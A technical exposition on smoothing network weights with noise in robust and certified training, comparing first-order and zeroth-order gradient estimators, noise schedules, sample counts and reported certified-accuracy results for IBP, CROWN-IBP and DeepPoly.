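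The noisy copies do not depend on each other, so four GPUs could process them in parallel, whereas the steps of one PGD attack must run in sequence. As a compromise between the two kinds of attack, one could run a shared ten-step attack and then two more steps on each of four copies, for a total of $10 + 4\times 3 = 22$ passes.

With $m=1$, sharing the attack saves no passes, since both versions take 11. Certified training has no attack to share and must recompute the bound for each copy, so using two copies doubles the computation.

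### Why one sample is unbiased

For a Lipschitz loss, the gradient at a single noisy copy of the weights is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed loss, meaning that its average over all possible noise draws equals that gradient.

Noisy copies land on a kink with probability zero, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the loss can change. Differentiation and averaging can therefore trade places:

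$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(\theta+z)\big].$$

Averaging over more copies reduces the estimate's variance but does not change its mean. With $m=1$, weight smoothing is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with fresh noise on the weights at every step, and it takes no more computation than training without noise.

A single estimate can still be far from the smoothed gradient. For the loss $|\theta|$ at $\theta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the sampled gradient is 1 with probability 0.69 and −1 with probability 0.31. Neither value is close to the smoothed gradient, which is their mean, 0.38. The optimiser therefore follows the smoothed slope only on average over many small steps.

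In adversarial training, the result is exact only if the attack finds the worst-case input. Otherwise the loss can have jumps, probably small, that the averaged gradients don't account for.

### Variance from the minibatch and from the noise

The estimated gradient varies because both the minibatch and the noise are random. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, separate the two contributions for networks with random weights. Suppose every one of $B$ independently drawn examples goes through each of the $m$ noisy copies. The variance of one entry of the gradient is then

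$$\frac{V_{\text{data}}}{B} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{mix}}}{Bm}.$$

$V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance between examples after averaging over the noise, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance between noise vectors after averaging over the examples. $V_{\text{mix}}$ is the remaining variance, which arises because the same noise affects different examples differently.

A larger minibatch does not reduce the middle term. When Wen and colleagues used one noise vector per minibatch, the variance in the networks they measured fell in proportion to $1/B$ at first, then levelled off once the noise term dominated. Using more noise vectors does not change the first term.

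Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, split the minibatch into $m$ parts and give each part its own noise vector. Each example then goes through one noisy copy instead of all $m$, so the number of passes is the same as for $m=1$. The noise term is still $V_{\text{noise}}/m$, and only the last term is larger, at $V_{\text{mix}}/B$.

For illustration, take $V_{\text{data}} = V_{\text{mix}} = 128$ and $V_{\text{noise}} = 1$:

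| Examples | Noise vectors | Arrangement | Variance | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | All examples at one copy | 3 | 1 |
| 128 | 4 | Split into four parts | 2.25 | 1 |
| 128 | 4 | All examples at every copy | 1.5 | 4 |
| 512 | 4 | Split into four parts | 0.75 | 4 |

With the larger compute budget, using new examples for each noise vector halves the variance compared with reusing the same 128. Independently drawn examples lower the variance in general because they also reduce the data term. The original scheme of Duchi and colleagues draws a new data point with each noise vector. Splitting also works with fresh attacks, and for $m=4$ it then takes 11 passes, compared with 14 for a shared attack.

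Flipout goes further and gives every example nearly independent noise. It draws one noise matrix $Z$ for a layer and changes the signs of its entries differently for each example $i$:

$$Z_i = Z \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are random vectors of 1s and −1s. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $Z_i$ has the same distribution as $Z$. The network can process the whole minibatch at once by applying the signs to each layer's inputs and outputs, which requires two matrix multiplications instead of one. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the variance kept falling in proportion to $1/B$ at every batch size they tried. Flipout roughly doubles the cost, so a step with a ten-step attack would take as much computation as about 22 ordinary passes.

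### Estimating the gradient from loss values alone

A zeroth-order estimator uses only loss values. It is based on the formula $\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[L(\theta+z)z]/\sigma^2$, which holds even if the loss has jumps. Sampling it directly gives very noisy estimates. If the loss is about 2 and $\sigma = 0.001$, each entry of a one-sample estimate has a standard deviation of about $2/0.001 = 2000$, even where the loss is almost flat.

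Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), a method from reinforcement learning that Balauca and colleagues adapt to certified training, reduces this noise by evaluating the loss at symmetric pairs of points. With $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(\theta+z_i)-L(\theta-z_i)}{2\sigma^2}\,z_i.$$

Subtracting the loss at one point from the loss at the other cancels the part they share. If the loss is higher at $\theta+z_i$ than at $\theta-z_i$, gradient descent moves the weights towards $\theta-z_i$, by an amount proportional to the difference.

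PGPE also adjusts each weight's noise scale $\sigma$ during training, whereas RGS uses a noise scale set in advance. If the loss tends to be above average when a weight's noise is unusually large, that weight's $\sigma$ shrinks. Near a minimum, this reduces the noise along steep directions, so the smoothed loss can fall partly because the smoothing is weaker rather than because the weights have reached a flatter region.

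For noise drawn uniformly from a ball, Lin and colleagues estimate the gradient from pairs of opposite points on the ball's surface. Surface points are enough because shifting the ball slightly changes the average loss over it only through the points that enter or leave at the edge. They show that the expected squared length of this estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of weights $d$, and contrast this with the quadratic dependence of an estimator that compares one noisy point with the centre.

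The number of weights matters so much because each pair measures the slope in only one direction. An estimate from $n$ pairs is a weighted sum of $n$ noise vectors, so it lies in a subspace of at most $n$ dimensions. Balauca and colleagues usually evaluate 256 noisy networks, or 128 pairs. Their small MNIST network has about 5,200 weights, so covering every direction would take about 10,400 noisy networks at each step.

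The resulting error is easiest to calculate where the loss is nearly linear, with gradient $g$. The total variance of the PGPE estimate is then

$$\frac{d+1}{n}\,\|g\|^2.$$

For 5,200 weights and 128 pairs, this is about $41\|g\|^2$, and the estimate is typically about 81 degrees from the true gradient. Following the estimate still lowers the loss on average, but only with small steps. The first-order estimator has no noise variance in this case, because every noisy copy has the same gradient.

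PGPE skips the backward pass, which takes about twice the computation of the forward pass. Evaluating 256 networks therefore takes about as much computation as 85 full passes, while RGS with $m=2$ takes two. The ratio of about 43 is close to the largest speed-up Balauca and colleagues report, a factor of 40. In adversarial training the saving would be negligible, because every loss evaluation would still require a PGD attack. With ten-step attacks, a population of 256 would require 2,560 passes for the attacks alone.

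Zeroth-order training is possible for small networks. Lin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST this way and got results comparable to gradient-based methods. But *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) concludes that in deep learning, zeroth-order methods either do worse than first-order ones or work only in particular settings, such as fine-tuning. In robust training, they are mainly used for certified bounds that are discontinuous or have no usable gradient.

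### Where averaged gradients go wrong

If the loss has jumps, the gradient of the average no longer equals the average of the gradients, so the first-order estimator is biased. The bias can even reverse the direction of the step. For example, suppose we minimise the one-neuron DeepPoly bound, which equals 1 for $w \le 0$ and $w$ for $w > 0$. At $w = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, its smoothed gradient, $\Phi(w/\sigma) - \varphi(w/\sigma)/\sigma$, is $0.50 - 0.80 = -0.30$, so gradient descent should increase $w$. Averaging the gradients gives only the first term, $+0.50$, which decreases $w$ instead.

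A single symmetric pair shows why PGPE avoids this error. With $z = 0.3$, the function is 0.3 at $w = 0.3$ and 1 at $w = -0.3$. The PGPE estimate is

$$\frac{0.3-1}{2\times 0.25}\times 0.3 = -0.42,$$

which has the correct sign. The ordinary gradients at the same two points are 1 and 0, and neither reflects the drop of 0.7 between them.

The first-order estimator does not account for the jump. Balauca and colleagues explain this by writing such a function as the sum of a step function and a continuous one. The step has zero gradient almost everywhere, so RGS minimises only the smoothed continuous part. In the example that part is $\max(w, 0)$, so RGS keeps moving $w$ left, where the original function takes its highest value on the range $w \le 1$. The true smoothed function has its minimum near $w = 0.26$.

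RGS can still find a good solution if the continuous part has its minima in about the same places as the whole function. With more than one weight, however, this decomposition does not always exist. For the function $\theta_1\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_2)$, which Balauca and colleagues give as an example, the averaged gradient is

$$\big(2\Phi(\theta_2/\sigma)-1,\; 0\big).$$

No function has this gradient. The second entry implies that the function does not depend on $\theta_2$, but the first implies that its slope along $\theta_1$ does. The point RGS reaches then depends on the path it takes.

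### Steep slopes and mixed estimators

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, studied the same bias in robot control, where contact between objects causes jumps. They point out that the spread of the sampled gradients does not reveal the bias. For a pure step function, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate appears perfectly precise.

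Replacing the jump with a steep slope removes the bias in theory but often not in practice. Suppose the one-neuron bound falls from 1 to 0 over a width of 0.001 around $w = 0$, with a slope of about −1000. With $\sigma = 0.5$, only about one noisy copy in 1,250 lands on the slope. The gradients at the other copies average about +0.50, and with $m=4$, all four copies miss the slope 99.7% of the time. The estimator has the right mean only because of rare, huge gradients. Gradient clipping, which is common in training, would remove most of their effect and bias the estimator again.

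In some of the control tasks that Suh and colleagues tried, the two estimators led to different solutions. In one, a moving ball has to transfer as much momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. First-order training adjusted the ball's path until it missed the bar, and could not recover. Zeroth-order training kept the ball hitting the bar, without crossing the jump in the loss where it starts to miss.

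Suh and colleagues combine the two estimates, $\hat g_1$ from gradients and $\hat g_0$ from loss values, into

$$\alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0.$$

A standard choice of $\alpha$ gives more weight to the less variable estimate, but near a jump this favours the first-order estimate because its variance looks small. They therefore lower $\alpha$ when the two estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this rule needs tuning for each task. They propose testing whether the sampled loss values vary more than the sampled gradients can explain, and using only the zeroth-order estimate if they do.

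On standard robot-control tasks, though, Onoda and colleagues got strong results by weighting the estimates by their variance at each time step, without any test for jumps. Variance seems to have been a bigger problem there than bias. Mixing is less promising for network weights because the zeroth-order estimate has such high variance. Even if the variance of a first-order sample were as large as $\|g\|^2$, a single PGPE pair in a network with 5,200 weights would get only about 0.02% of the weight in the mix. The mixed estimate would then miss almost all of the effect of a jump.

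## Choosing the number of samples and the noise scale

A larger sample count $m$ makes each gradient estimate more accurate but requires more computation. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how many training steps the added accuracy saves. For convex losses, theory gives an explicit answer.

### A bound for convex losses

In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi and colleagues analyse an accelerated form of gradient descent, which uses a kind of momentum that speeds up convergence on smooth functions. Suppose the loss is convex with Lipschitz constant $G$, and the best weights lie at distance $D$ from the starting point. After $T$ steps with $m$ noisy gradients each, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most

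$$\frac{10\,G D\,d^{1/4}}{T} + \frac{5\,G D}{\sqrt{Tm}}.$$

The first term comes from smoothing over $d$ weights. For noise from a ball whose radius starts at $u$, it has two parts. The first, $6GD^2\sqrt d/(uT)$, reflects the curvature of the smoothed loss, which limits the size of each step. The second, $4Gu/T$, reflects the difference between the smoothed loss and the original. Increasing $u$ lowers the first part and raises the second. Duchi and colleagues choose $u = D\,d^{1/4}$, which makes the two parts $6GD\,d^{1/4}/T$ and $4GD\,d^{1/4}/T$. Gaussian noise leads to the same bound.

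The second term comes from the randomness of the gradients and does not depend on the number of weights. Averaging $m$ samples divides the variance of the gradient estimate by $m$. Smoothing makes this averaging useful in theory, because the standard bounds for losses with kinks are of order $GD/\sqrt T$ no matter how many gradients one averages at each step.

Extra samples help until the first term dominates, which happens when $m$ is of order $T/\sqrt d$. For 100,000 steps and 10 million weights, $T/\sqrt d$ is about 32. Raising $m$ from 1 to 32 lowers the bound from $0.021\,GD$ to $0.0084\,GD$, while an unlimited number of samples would lower it only to $0.0056\,GD$.

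These figures are for a fixed number of steps. If the total number of gradients $Tm$ is fixed instead, the second term does not change and the first grows in proportion to $m$, so the bound is lowest at $m=1$.

Deep networks are not convex, so the bound does not apply to them, and the threshold of 32 is at most a rough guide. With 10 million weights, the theorem's initial noise radius, $D\,d^{1/4}$, is 56 times the distance from the starting point to the best weights. Noise that large works for a convex loss with a single Lipschitz constant, but it would erase anything a deep network had learned.

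### Fewer steps but more gradients

Duchi and colleagues tested the prediction on linear regression with absolute errors, a convex loss with a kink wherever the model's output equals its target. They generated 1,000 data points and counted the steps needed to reach a set accuracy. The table gives their average step counts over 20 runs with 400 weights, and the total number of gradients, which is the number of steps times $m$.

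| Samples per step $m$ | Steps | Total gradients (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,262 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 656 | 1,310 |
| 5 | 326 | 1,630 |
| 20 | 179 | 3,580 |
| 100 | 134 | 13,400 |
| 10,000 | 115 | 1,150,000 |

A second sample almost halves the number of steps and raises the total number of gradients by only 4%. Further samples help less, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers the number of steps by only about 11%. The number of steps levels off at a value that rises with dimension, as the theory predicts. With 10,000 samples, the method needed 47 steps for 50 weights and 164 steps for 1,600 weights.

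The total number of gradients rises throughout the table, so extra samples save time only in some circumstances, such as when the gradients are computed in parallel. If $m$ machines each compute one gradient, a step takes little longer than with a single sample. The machines must also combine their results, which takes about $\log m$ rounds of communication if they are arranged as a tree, so the speed-up is of order $m/\log m$.

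Extra samples also help when updating the weights takes more computation than computing a gradient. Duchi and colleagues give the example of learning a distance measure for data points with $d$ features. The unknown is a $d\times d$ matrix that must not have negative eigenvalues. Restoring this property after each update takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, while one gradient takes only $d^2$. With 100 features, an update therefore takes roughly as much computation as 100 gradients. In their experiment at this size, increasing the number of samples $m$ reduced the total computing time up to $m=64$, and $m=128$ did no better.

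Neural networks rarely benefit in this way, because an ordinary update takes only a few operations per weight. Computing a gradient takes far more, especially in adversarial training, where each gradient may need its own inner attack.

### Whether the noise itself helps

Some of the benefit of extra samples might come from averaging over more training examples. To check this, Duchi and colleagues compared their method with one that computes all $m$ gradients at the current weights, without noise. They used a loss that still has kinks no matter how many data points it averages over, and they gave the noise-free method the best of several step-size schedules. With $m=1$, the two methods performed about equally. As $m$ grew, the noise-free method improved moderately, while the smoothed method needed far fewer steps.

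Adding noise to the weights makes sense near a kink in the loss, because some samples then land on the other side of it. Averaging gradients computed at a single point would not reveal the kink, however many were used.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, however, because only the smoothed method used acceleration. A cleaner comparison would run the accelerated method with and without noise. Duchi and colleagues say they do not fully know whether smoothing is necessary.

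### Sample counts in neural networks

Balauca and colleagues measured how the sample count affects zeroth-order certified training. They trained a small MNIST network with PGPE, which estimates the gradient from loss values at pairs of noisy weights, and used DeepPoly to bound the loss. Before this training, the network could already be certified on 94.02% of images.

| Noisy networks per step | Certified accuracy (%) | GPU-hours |
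|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94.07 | 88 |
| 128 | 94.13 | 160 |
| 256 | 94.19 | 304 |
| 512 | 94.22 | 596 |
| 1,024 | 94.50 | 1,192 |

The improvements are small for the computation involved. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so training with 64 networks raised the number of certified images by five, and training with 1,024 raised it by 48. The run with 64 also used a lower learning rate, since the usual one made training unstable. Accuracy rises with every row of the table, but each row has only one result, so chance could account for the smallest differences.

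The effect is clearer in the training curves, where the loss fell more slowly with fewer samples. When Balauca and colleagues plotted the estimated loss along the gradient direction, it looked smooth only with 512 sampled networks. But they used 256 in their main experiments, some of which already took more than a week on eight GPUs.

For first-order training, Balauca and colleagues used $m=2$ throughout. Each sample is a complete gradient rather than a slope along one random direction. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, an epoch took 2.2 GPU-hours with two gradients per step, compared with an estimated 48 for PGPE. They varied the sample count only for PGPE and based the choice of two gradients on earlier results from Duchi and colleagues.

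A few samples per step can be enough because training also averages over steps. When the learning rate is small, the weights barely move from one step to the next, so the noise in successive gradients partly cancels. For example, the loss $|\theta|$ at $\theta = 0.05$ with $\sigma=0.1$ has a smoothed slope of 0.38. One step with $m=100$ samples and a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight by 0.0038 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. A hundred steps with $m=1$ and a learning rate of 0.0001 use the same number of gradients and give almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation.

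Experiments on ordinary image classification also suggest that a few samples are enough. Bisla and colleagues split each minibatch between the noise vectors and varied the number of vectors from one to eight. The table shows their results for a wide residual network, WRN16-8, trained with basic data augmentation. Errors are percentages of validation images.

| Noise vectors | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Seconds per step |
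|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 20.6 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | — |
| 2 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 19.1 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 18.9 | 0.196 |

A single noise vector produced most of the improvement on CIFAR-100, whereas most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the additional vectors. With stronger data augmentation, the benefit of extra vectors often disappeared. A larger network, WRN28-10, had CIFAR-100 errors of 15.9, 16.2, 15.8 and 15.9% with one, two, four and eight vectors, respectively.

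Splitting the minibatch slows training even though the number of passes stays the same, because GPUs are less efficient on small batches. With eight parts, training took almost twice as long as ordinary training. Splitting also changes batch normalisation, because the network computes its statistics separately on each part, which has only 16 examples when a minibatch of 128 is split into eight. This can affect accuracy by itself, so the table may not show the effect of the noise alone.

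### Too little noise and too much

The sample count affects how accurately training follows the smoothed loss, and the noise scale determines the shape of that loss. Balauca and colleagues illustrate the effect of the noise scale with a one-weight function that has a false minimum between −1.5 and 0. The false minimum remains at $\sigma=0.25$ and disappears at $\sigma=0.5$. At $\sigma=1$, smoothing also moves the global minimum far from its true position.

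These values apply only to this example. If the function were stretched horizontally by a factor of 10, $\sigma$ would have to be 10 times as large to have the same effect. The right noise scale depends on how wide the false minima are compared with the good ones, and neither width is known in advance for a real network.

When Balauca and colleagues trained with PGPE for 50 epochs at different noise scales, the workable range was between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, and the exact value within it made little difference. These scales are larger than the $10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$ used in their plots of a small network's DeepPoly loss, even though the largest of those already erased the underlying minimum.

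The two results may be compatible. The plots follow a single direction from one set of weights, and a loss that looks flat there may still fall over longer distances or in other directions. PGPE also adjusts its noise scale during training. But the difference between the results suggests that such plots are a poor way to choose $\sigma$ and that short training runs at several scales are more reliable.

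Larger noise also requires more samples. Suppose the loss has curvature 200 along some direction. With $\sigma=0.01$, the gradient in that direction varies between noisy copies with a standard deviation of $200\times0.01=2$. Doubling $\sigma$ raises this to 4, so the average needs four times as many samples to have the same error. At a kink the effect is limited, because the gradients on either side differ by a fixed amount regardless of $\sigma$.

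Balauca and colleagues saw a similar effect in PGPE when they estimated the smoothed loss from only 32 noisy networks. Increasing $\sigma$ removed the large bumps in the loss but added small-scale roughness from sampling.

### Noise and convergence without convexity

More samples cannot correct a smoothed loss that differs too much from the original. Li and colleagues prove a convergence bound that does not require convexity, for training with one noisy gradient per step. If the original loss has smoothness constant $\beta$, the average squared length of its gradient over the run is at most a sum of terms that shrink as training continues, plus

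$$2\beta^2\sigma^2 d.$$

This last term never shrinks. It arises because the gradients at the noisy and clean weights can differ by up to $\beta$ times the length of the noise, and the square of that length averages $\sigma^2 d$. With 10 million weights and $\sigma=0.001$, the term is $20\beta^2$.

The bound can be very pessimistic. For a quadratic loss, the errors in the gradient at $\theta+z$ and $\theta-z$ cancel, so the smoothed loss has the same gradient as the original and training can converge to the same minimum. The proof also assumes a finite $\beta$, which a robust loss with kinks does not have. Even so, the noise that makes the loss smoother can also move its minima.

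Li and colleagues try to reduce this conflict by mixing the smoothed loss with the original:

$$q\,L_\sigma(\theta) + (1-q)\,L(\theta).$$

With $q=0.5$, the lasting term falls to a quarter of its earlier size, so $\sigma$ can double before the term returns to that size. The experiments raised $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.015, and the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.2% to 81.2%. However, each step also used two minibatches and twice the computation, so the larger noise may not explain the whole gain.

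Mixing the smoothed and unsmoothed losses is less attractive when the loss is robust. The unsmoothed half of the mixture keeps any kink in the robust loss at half its original size, so no amount of noise makes a kinked loss smooth. This matters less for the ordinary loss, which Li and colleagues used.

### Shrinking the noise during training

The noise scale can change during training. Graduated optimisation starts with heavy smoothing, which removes narrow minima, and then reduces it so that the optimiser ends on the original loss. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) identifies a family of non-convex functions for which this method provably reaches the global minimum. Broadly, the minimum must move only a short way each time the noise shrinks, and each smoothed function must be bowl-shaped around its own minimum.

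Sato and Iiduka (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested shrinking noise on 16 standard 50-variable test functions. On several, it did much better than two well-known global search methods. They also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, reducing the noise after every epoch. With initial noise scales of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, training never reached a clearly lower loss than ordinary gradient descent, and it matched gradient descent only once the noise was almost zero.

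They suspect that the number of weights is the cause. Smoothing had earlier worked on a neural network with 23,860 weights, while theirs had about 11.2 million. The experiment measured the training loss, so it does not rule out a benefit for generalisation. It also used the ordinary loss, which gradient descent can usually minimise well without help. Certified losses that jump are harder to minimise, so smoothing can help more with them.

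Balauca and colleagues shrink the noise in first-order certified training. They start at $\sigma=0.001$ and multiply it by 0.4 at each of the two learning rate drops, ending at 0.00016. The learning rate falls by a factor of five each time. That is faster than $\sigma$, as the analysis by Andrieu and colleagues requires for Lipschitz losses, but slower than $\sigma^3$, as it requires for losses with jumps. The guarantee in any case assumes exact gradients and unlimited training time.

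The convex theory of Duchi and colleagues also uses shrinking noise, with a radius roughly proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. A constant radius proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps, gives the same rate, but it requires knowing $T$ in advance.

Ordinary training already adds noise to the weights, and this noise shrinks as the learning rate falls. Sato and Iiduka point out that the random choice of minibatch displaces the weights at each step by an amount of order $\lambda s/\sqrt B$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the minibatch size, and $s$ measures how much gradients vary between examples. The next gradient is computed at the displaced weights, so on average gradient descent follows a slightly smoothed loss. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of five reduces this smoothing by the same factor, even when no noise is deliberately added.

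### Growing the noise during training

Bisla and colleagues do the opposite and increase the noise, on the grounds that flatness matters more as training approaches its final minimum. At step $t$ of $T$, their noise parameter is

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_0\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\big(1-\cos(\pi t/T)\big)\Big).$$

The parameter $\gamma$ rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at $(1+\alpha)\gamma_0$. Many of the experiments used $\alpha = 15$, so $\gamma$ grew by a factor of 16.

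On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, WRN16-8 had an error of 20.6% without noise, 20.1% with a constant noise scale and 18.9% with a growing one. But with a 110-layer pyramid network on the same dataset, constant noise did slightly better than growing noise in two of three comparisons (18.0% against 18.2%, and 17.0% against 17.3%).

Increasing the noise during training may also help the optimiser cope with strong perturbations. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that training converged better when they increased the noise gradually than when they applied it at full strength from the start. Increasing the noise also suits a falling learning rate. Late in training the steps are small, so the optimiser averages over more noise draws before the weights move far and can tolerate more variance in each draw.

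Shrinking the noise during training helps the optimiser reach a low value of the original loss, whereas growing it favours a flat region at the end. Certified training with tight relaxations suffers mainly from poor optimisation, which is a reason to shrink the noise. Robust overfitting appears late in training. In the network that Wu and colleagues studied, the loss landscape sharpened only in the second half of training, so growing noise would be strongest when it is most needed. None of these experiments compares the two schedules on a robust loss, so the choice remains a matter of judgement.

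### Scaling the noise to the weights

A single noise scale for the whole network affects small weights more than large ones. Noise of 0.01 hardly changes a filter whose weights are around 1 but overwhelms one whose weights are around 0.001. *SmoothOut* (2018) therefore scales uniformly distributed noise to the norm of each filter. Bisla and colleagues do the same with Gaussian noise and compare it with noise of the same scale on every weight. Filter-scaled noise gave a lower error in all 12 of their comparisons, by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

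When noise is scaled by the filter norm, filters with more weights receive relatively stronger noise. Li and colleagues add noise with standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta^{(j)}\|$ to each weight in filter $j$, where $\|\theta^{(j)}\|$ is the norm of the whole filter. If the filter has $k$ weights, the noise vector's length is about $\sigma\sqrt k$ times the filter's norm. A $3\times3$ filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights, so at $\sigma=0.01$ the noise is 24% as long as the filter. With 512 channels, it is 68% as long. Dividing $\sigma$ by $\sqrt k$ would make the relative noise equal across filters.

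Noise scales from different papers are hard to compare because they can be defined differently. Balauca and colleagues use 0.001 as an absolute change to each weight, while Li and colleagues multiply 0.01 by a filter's norm. The best value also depends on the task, even within one method. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.003.

They also tried adapting the noise to past gradients. Leaving out the filter scaling, the variance for weight $i$ at step $t$ is

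$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\eta\sum_{s<t}\rho^{\,t-s-1}g_{s,i}^2}},$$

where $g_{s,i}$ is the weight's gradient at step $s$, $\rho$ makes older gradients count less, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. Weights with large recent gradients receive less noise. Compared with filter scaling alone, this raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points across four networks, without extra passes.

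The same rule could make weight smoothing less effective in robust training. The gradient can stay large on both sides of a kink in the loss, so the rule would reduce the noise on the weights along which the loss needs smoothing.

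## Results in certified training

Some of the upper bounds that certified training minimises jump as the weights change, a problem that weight smoothing could address. Balauca and colleagues tested whether smoothing makes those bounds usable for training.

### Interval bounds and DeepPoly

A rectified linear unit is easy to bound if its input always has the same sign. If the sign can vary, a convex relaxation has to approximate the unit, which can make the bound loose.

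Interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores how units depend on each other. DeepPoly tracks these dependencies by storing, as formulas, the two lines that bound each unit. To bound a later quantity, it substitutes these formulas layer by layer until only the network's input remains, so terms that depend on the same pixel can cancel.

For example, take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) - x$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. The true range of $f$ is 0.5 to 1. IBP puts the unit's output between 0 and 1.5, subtracts an $x$ that it treats as independent, and gets a range from −1 to 2.5. DeepPoly uses the lower line $x+0.5$ and the upper line $0.75(x+1)$. Subtracting $x$ from each gives

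$$0.5 \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 0.75 - 0.25x \;\le\; 1,$$

which is exact in this case.

DeepPoly repeats the substitution for every layer, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas IBP needs only one sweep through the network. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that takes the ranges of the hidden units from IBP and uses DeepPoly only for the final output.

### Why looser bounds trained better networks

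Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on a single network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They certified it with each relaxation at a range of radii and computed the area under the resulting curve. The area was 0.73 for IBP, 2.15 for CROWN-IBP and 3.36 for DeepPoly. When they trained with the same relaxations, the order reversed. At a radius of 0.3, IBP certified 86.8% of images, CROWN-IBP 75.4% and DeepPoly 70.2%.

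Researchers tried to resolve this paradox by modifying the relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but improving one property often made another worse. Smoothing avoids this trade-off because it leaves the relaxations unchanged and averages the loss computed from them.

### The experiments

Balauca and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their CNN3 has 5,200 weights on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. The deeper CNN5 has 166,000 on MNIST and 281,000 on CIFAR-10, and a wider version, CNN5-L, has 1.25 million. Leading work on certified training uses CNN7, which has about 17 million weights on CIFAR-10.

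Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Jovanović and colleagues had verified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Balauca and colleagues instead verified every network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that splits a problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Their comparison therefore depends less on how well each network suits a particular relaxation.

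The experiments tested zeroth-order training with PGPE, using 256 noisy networks per step, and first-order training with RGS, using $m=2$. Both methods started with a noise scale of $\sigma = 0.001$.

### Zeroth-order training of very small networks

The table shows certified accuracy for CNN3, in per cent. "Plain" means gradient descent without smoothing.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, plain | IBP, PGPE | CROWN-IBP, plain | CROWN-IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, plain | DeepPoly, PGPE |
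|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 70.55 | 71.95 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 35.75 | 37.51 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.66 | 21.40 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

IBP was best in every row with plain training, and DeepPoly was best in every row with PGPE. DeepPoly with PGPE also beat plain IBP at the two smaller radii, but plain IBP was the best of all the methods at the larger radii.

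Much of the change in ranking comes from IBP getting worse. On MNIST at 0.1, DeepPoly went from 1.2 points behind IBP to 4.5 points ahead because it gained 1.5 points and IBP lost 4.2. The IBP training loss has no jumps for smoothing to remove, so IBP's drop in performance probably reflects the weaknesses of PGPE, which explores only 128 directions per step.

Besides smoothing, the two columns for each relaxation also differ in initialisation and training length. PGPE started from an adversarially trained network and ran for 150 epochs, while plain training started from a special initialisation for IBP and ran for 70 epochs on MNIST and 160 on CIFAR-10. RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same initialisation and schedule as plain training. On MNIST at 0.1, it raised DeepPoly to 91.88% and lowered IBP only to 90.46%.

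The population-size results in the previous section come from a different setup and cannot be compared with these. In that setup, CNN3 had a certified accuracy of 94.02% before PGPE training began, which is higher than the 91.53% it reached in the main results.

Smoothing had its largest effect on an even smaller network, CNN3-tiny, which has about 1,100 weights. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.1.

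| Training method | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| IBP, plain | 82.46 |
| DeepPoly, plain | 68.47 |
| DeepPoly, RGS | 82.66 |
| DeepPoly, PGPE | 85.00 |
| α-CROWN, PGPE | 85.15 |

RGS raised DeepPoly by 14 points, which brought it level with IBP. PGPE did even better, although RGS beat it on CNN3. Balauca and colleagues attribute this change in ranking to network size, since 128 directions cover about 12% of the dimensions of CNN3-tiny but only 2.5% of those of CNN3. The bias of RGS at jumps may also have contributed, because it would be easier to notice on a network where PGPE estimates the gradient reasonably well.

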